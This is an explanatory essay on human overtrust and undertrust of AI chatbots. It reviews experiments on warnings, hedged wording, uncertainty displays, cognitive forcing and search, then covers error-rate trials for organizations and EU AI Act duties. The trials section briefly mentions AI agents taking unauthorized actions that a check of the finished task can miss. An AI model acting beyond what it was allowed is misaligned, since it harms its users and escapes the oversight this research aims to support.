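This reaches 90% after 125 new answers and 95% only after 500. Even a user who checks ten answers a week, far more than most do, would take almost a year to check 500, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model again. Users would do better to discount the old record heavily as soon as the model changes, but companies often update a chatbot without changing how it looks.

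The same problem could arise between free and paid versions. People who have only used a weaker free model may underrate the best paid one, and people who read about the best model's achievements may expect too much of the free one. No study seems to have compared the two groups' beliefs with the accuracy of the models they use.

The harm from undertrust is easy to overlook because nobody sees the mistakes an unused system would have prevented. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, people with ChatGPT got 3.6 more problems right out of 20 than people without it. ChatGPT was wrong a third of the time, but someone who refused to use it for that reason would still have done much worse.

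### Underestimating progress

People who follow AI closely have also underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but his forecasts were still well below the actual results on some measures.

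| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

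The largest miss was in mathematics. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a recent speedup would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, a similar step later on may take it from 10% to 20%, so a forecast of 12% would be far too low.

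Some forecasts were too high, the best known being *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the measures they could count was at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Forecasters who expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now were right, as Todd acknowledges. Most of the forecasts in the table are about tests and revenue, so they show that people underestimated the abilities of the best models, but they don't measure how often an ordinary chatbot makes mistakes.

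The same person can easily underestimate AI on one task and overtrust it on another. The woman taking warfarin might guess that AI is decades away from solving a famous mathematical problem, yet accept its answer about ibuprofen without checking it. Learning that AI can already solve such problems would correct her guess, but it could also make her trust the ibuprofen answer more, because she might assume that a model that good at mathematics must know about common painkillers.

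As models improve, a belief that once overestimated them can become accurate, or even too skeptical. The people who thought in 2024 that ChatGPT could solve almost 18 of the 20 logic problems were wrong about the model at the time, but may well be right about its successors. If so, their trust became justified without their learning anything, and they are no better prepared for the next task that a model can't do.

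## Which measures bring trust closer to performance

The easiest way to stop people following wrong answers is to make them distrust every answer. That would protect the woman taking warfarin from bad advice about ibuprofen, but it would also lead her to ignore good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore count reliance as appropriate only if people follow AI advice when it helps and not when it doesn't. A measure that makes people less likely to follow good and bad advice alike reduces trust without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

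Less trust can still be worth having if a system is wrong often enough. Suppose a remedy cuts the share of right answers that people follow by x, and the share of wrong answers by y. If the system is right with probability p, and G and L are again the gain from following a right answer and the loss from following a wrong one, the remedy brings, on average,

(1 − p) × y × L − p × x × G.

A remedy that helps with a weak model can therefore do harm with a strong one. In most of the experiments below, the AI was wrong on a quarter to a half of the questions, so almost any remedy looks better in them than it would with a current chatbot.

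### Warnings

Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them tasks of both kinds. According to Scientific American, students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to check them. The warning had no significant effect on the mathematics problems, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline.

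The experiment measured checking, so it can't show whether the students who checked made fewer mistakes. A student who ignored the warning about mathematics may even have been right to do so, given how much models have improved at it. Warnings go out of date, and people who notice that one is wrong have a reason to ignore later ones.

A warning can also change what people think of AI in general without changing how they respond to a particular text. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they believed a human or an AI had written it. Discrediting AI as a source beforehand lowered general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. A plain disclaimer that such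 information may be misleading had no effect.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three measures with 400 participants, who solved logic problems and estimated quantities in pictures. One was a permanent disclaimer like the one ChatGPT displays, another highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high, and the third gave advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), all three reduced overreliance in at least some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some groups, people became more confident after a poor decision about whether to follow the AI.

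Disclaimers are probably so common because they cost companies almost nothing and take readers only a glance to read. Liao and Sundar's small warning icon made no difference to trust either.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

Unlike a general disclaimer, a hedge attached to one answer can tell the user which answer to doubt. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", citing an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024). In that experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from an AI search tool that got four of the questions right. First-person hedges cut agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised people's accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges, such as "there is uncertainty, but it seems like", had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant.

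Some of the AI's answers carried a hedge and others didn't, so it is possible to compare how often people followed each kind.

| Wording of the hedge | Right answers followed, without and with a hedge | Wrong answers followed, without and with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% and 89% | 56% and 48% |
| Impersonal | 95% and 83% | 67% and 52% |

The impersonal hedge lowered trust in right answers almost as much as in wrong ones. People followed 12 percentage points fewer of the right answers and 15 points fewer of the wrong ones. The first-person hedge did better, with drops of 3 and 8 points. But by the formula above, with G equal to L, even that hedge helps on balance only if fewer than about 74% of the hedged answers are right. If a model hedged every answer and was right 90% of the time, the hedging would make its users miss more right answers than it helped them avoid wrong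 ones. These comparisons are exploratory, so the 74% is rough.

First-person hedges also lowered people's intention to trust the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, a drawback for whoever runs it. People who had no AI got 74% of the questions right, slightly more than the best group with AI. That result is less damning because the tool was wrong half of the time.

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer hard medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red.

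| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score per answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score per reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the AI more, whether its answers were right or wrong. One possible reason is that a few red words make the rest of the answer look verified. The shading was also based on the probability of each word, which can be low because a synonym would fit equally well, even when the model's confidence in the fact is high. It can also be high when that confidence is low.

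People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked answers less often. They clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. Their accuracy didn't rise, which counts against this explanation, but it didn't fall either, so they may only have skipped searches that wouldn't have helped.

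The researchers deliberately left the model's overconfident uncertainty estimates uncorrected, so the experiment tested the effect of showing poor estimates. A simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, suggests that better estimates would help people more.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they see or accept an AI's answer, such as a wait or a request for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test, in which 199 participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion with an explanation, some had to get past a forcing step, and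 some worked without AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing prevented some errors but barely changed overall accuracy. If a quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, these averages imply that people's accuracy when the AI was *right* fell from about 72% to 67%. The overall difference wasn't significant, so that 5-point loss may be noise. If it is real, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the questions with wrong advice and lowered it by 5 points on the rest, a net gain of one point. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same effects would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if following bad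 advice did at least five times as much harm as missing good advice.

People also found the system more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Those who enjoy mental effort did better with forcing on both the choice of ingredient and the complete replacement, while the others improved significantly only on the choice of ingredient.

Later results on cognitive forcing are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists it among the methods with a positive influence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations about which psychiatric patients might become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many prompts that they stop reading them.

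Agents raise a slightly different problem because users often have to judge a plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The researchers conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental workload. Its advantage over the what-if question was significant, but its advantage over no question was not, at least in the direct comparison.

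Their adjusted analysis gives the opposite result, with the assumptions group having less than half the odds of a correct judgment that the no-question group had. It also reverses the order of all four groups and finds flawed drafts easier to judge than sound ones, although the raw figures show they were harder. Right and wrong judgments seem to have been swapped in the analysis. If so, it would support the assumptions question after all. Until this is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence either way. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although the group that received it accepted flawed drafts most often.

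Forcing users to slow down may work better if it happens only when they need it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) imposed a pause when a user's trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance and improved final decisions. Showing a ten-second "AI is thinking" message when trust was low did not reduce underreliance. An ordinary chatbot would first need a way to measure how much its user trusts it.

A more basic limit is that thinking longer helps only people who already know something about the subject. In the meal experiment, people without AI correctly answered 49% of the questions on which the AI gave wrong advice, so they had some knowledge to draw on. The woman with the sore back can think about warfarin for ten minutes and be no closer to the answer. A pause helps her only if she uses it to read the leaflet or phone the pharmacist.

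### A search engine beside the chatbot

Web search could help people catch a chatbot's mistakes, but many don't use it even when it is readily available. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot with a web search button next to it. The chatbot answered three of the questions correctly, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Of the 199, 82 people used ordinary websites to check every question, and 63 used them to check none. Whether the chatbot was right had no significant effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, even though they most needed to check.

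The number of ordinary web pages people visited didn't predict their accuracy, but consulting another AI source did. But the benefit was significant only when the first chatbot had been right. Checking with a second AI seems to have helped people trust right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones.

Web search may still help. Everyone in the experiment could search, so there was no comparison group to show what search adds. The researchers also chose questions on which online sources conflict and took the wrong options from common misleading search results, so someone who searched would often have found the chatbot's mistake repeated. Looking up a drug interaction in an official leaflet is a much easier check.

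Having a chatbot may also lead people to search less. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw plain AI responses used their own web searches for 19% of their answers, compared with 93% for people without AI.

People can favor checking AI's output without being able to judge it. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI's output, but they reported less growth in their ability to evaluate its accuracy. One student had learned to ask for a link to every paper and see "whether the paper actually exists". The same kind of check would have caught the invented cases that lawyers cited in Mata v. Avianca, but it won't show whether a chatbot has summarized a real paper correctly.

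### Teaching people where a model fails

Training has the same two-sided problem as a warning. A course that shows students ten failures teaches them that a model can fail, which most of them already know, but not how often it fails or on which tasks. To improve calibration, the course would also have to include successes, in roughly the proportion students will encounter, and let students guess before they see the correct answer.

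The evidence is limited and mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task, but it cites a 2025 study titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Both findings can be right, because a student can learn to write better prompts and ask more questions and still accept a convincing wrong answer.

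Practice with feedback has better support, as the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest. Shaw and Nave at the Wharton School gave people feedback on each item and paid them for correct answers, and Scientific American reports that both measures reduced deference to faulty AI but didn't eliminate it. Feedback also trains people on only one system and one kind of task, so a programmer who has learned where a coding agent fails has learned little about how reliable its tax advice is.

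### Trials on the real task

Before an organization lets people depend on a system, it can test the system on real cases and have someone independently check every result, rather than rely on its staff's impressions. By the rule of three, about 300 representative cases without an error put the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Higher stakes call for a higher reliance threshold, which takes more cases to establish.

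| Loss from a wrong output | Reliance threshold | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 4G | 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 9G | 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99G | 99% | 299 | 473 |

The organization should set the number of cases in advance, because the 95% no longer holds if it can keep adding cases until the result looks good.

Low-stakes tasks take little effort to test. Establishing a 1% bound on the error rate is a lot of work but manageable for a hospital or a law firm, since 300 cases at five minutes each take 25 hours. One person at home would have to rely on other people's published results.

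The hard parts of the trial are choosing representative cases and checking the AI's answers independently. The cases have to resemble what users will type, with details missing, rather than tidy exam questions. The checkers should write down their own answer before they see the AI's, or they may defer to it and miss the errors the trial is meant to find. If people will decide what to do with the output, the trial has to include them too, as Bean and colleagues' trial did.

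A good system can also fail a strict trial. A system that errs on 0.5% of cases meets a 99% accuracy threshold, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake (0.995^300). A system that fails the trial may still meet the threshold, but the organization can't yet be confident that it does.

Rare cases are the biggest gap in this kind of testing. If one patient in 1,000 has a particular dangerous combination of drugs, a sample of 300 patients will include nobody like that 74% of the time. The system could get every such case wrong and still pass. The remedy is to test dangerous cases deliberately and count the results separately. An agent's unauthorized actions also need their own test and count, because a check of the finished task can miss them.

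Conditions also change after the trial, as they did when Summer Yue moved her agent to her real inbox. Correct answers can change too. When Yazan and colleagues ran their experiment, the correct answer to their question about which country has the most forest per person was Suriname, but by late November it was Guyana.

Model updates can make a trial's result too pessimistic as easily as too optimistic. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take all their questions from a collection that language models had answered badly, but found that current models got most of them right. A trial covers only the version it tested, so an organization needs to keep its test cases, add new ones and rerun them all after each update.

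### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with overtrust in two articles. Article 4 requires organizations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as best they can, that their staff and others operating the systems for them have enough AI literacy. These measures must consider people's knowledge and training and the setting in which they use the system. The duty took effect on February 2, 2025, and doesn't cover someone asking a chatbot about her own medicines at home.

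Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including tools for screening job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stay aware of automation bias. The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty on companies in Article 4 with a duty on the Commission and member states to *encourage* AI literacy. It also proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The wording and dates of the 2024 text may therefore not match what companies are required to do now.

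No published study appears to have measured whether either duty makes people follow fewer wrong answers or reject more right ones. The experiments on warnings raise some doubt about Article 14, because its clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of that bias. "Our findings suggest that awareness alone isn't enough," Chi Vu, who worked on the Boston University experiment, told Scientific American. The power to override an output may matter more, if the overseer has the time and information to use it. Regulators could test whether the duties work by having organizations insert known errors into the cases their staff review, and record how many errors the staff catch and how many correct outputs they reject.
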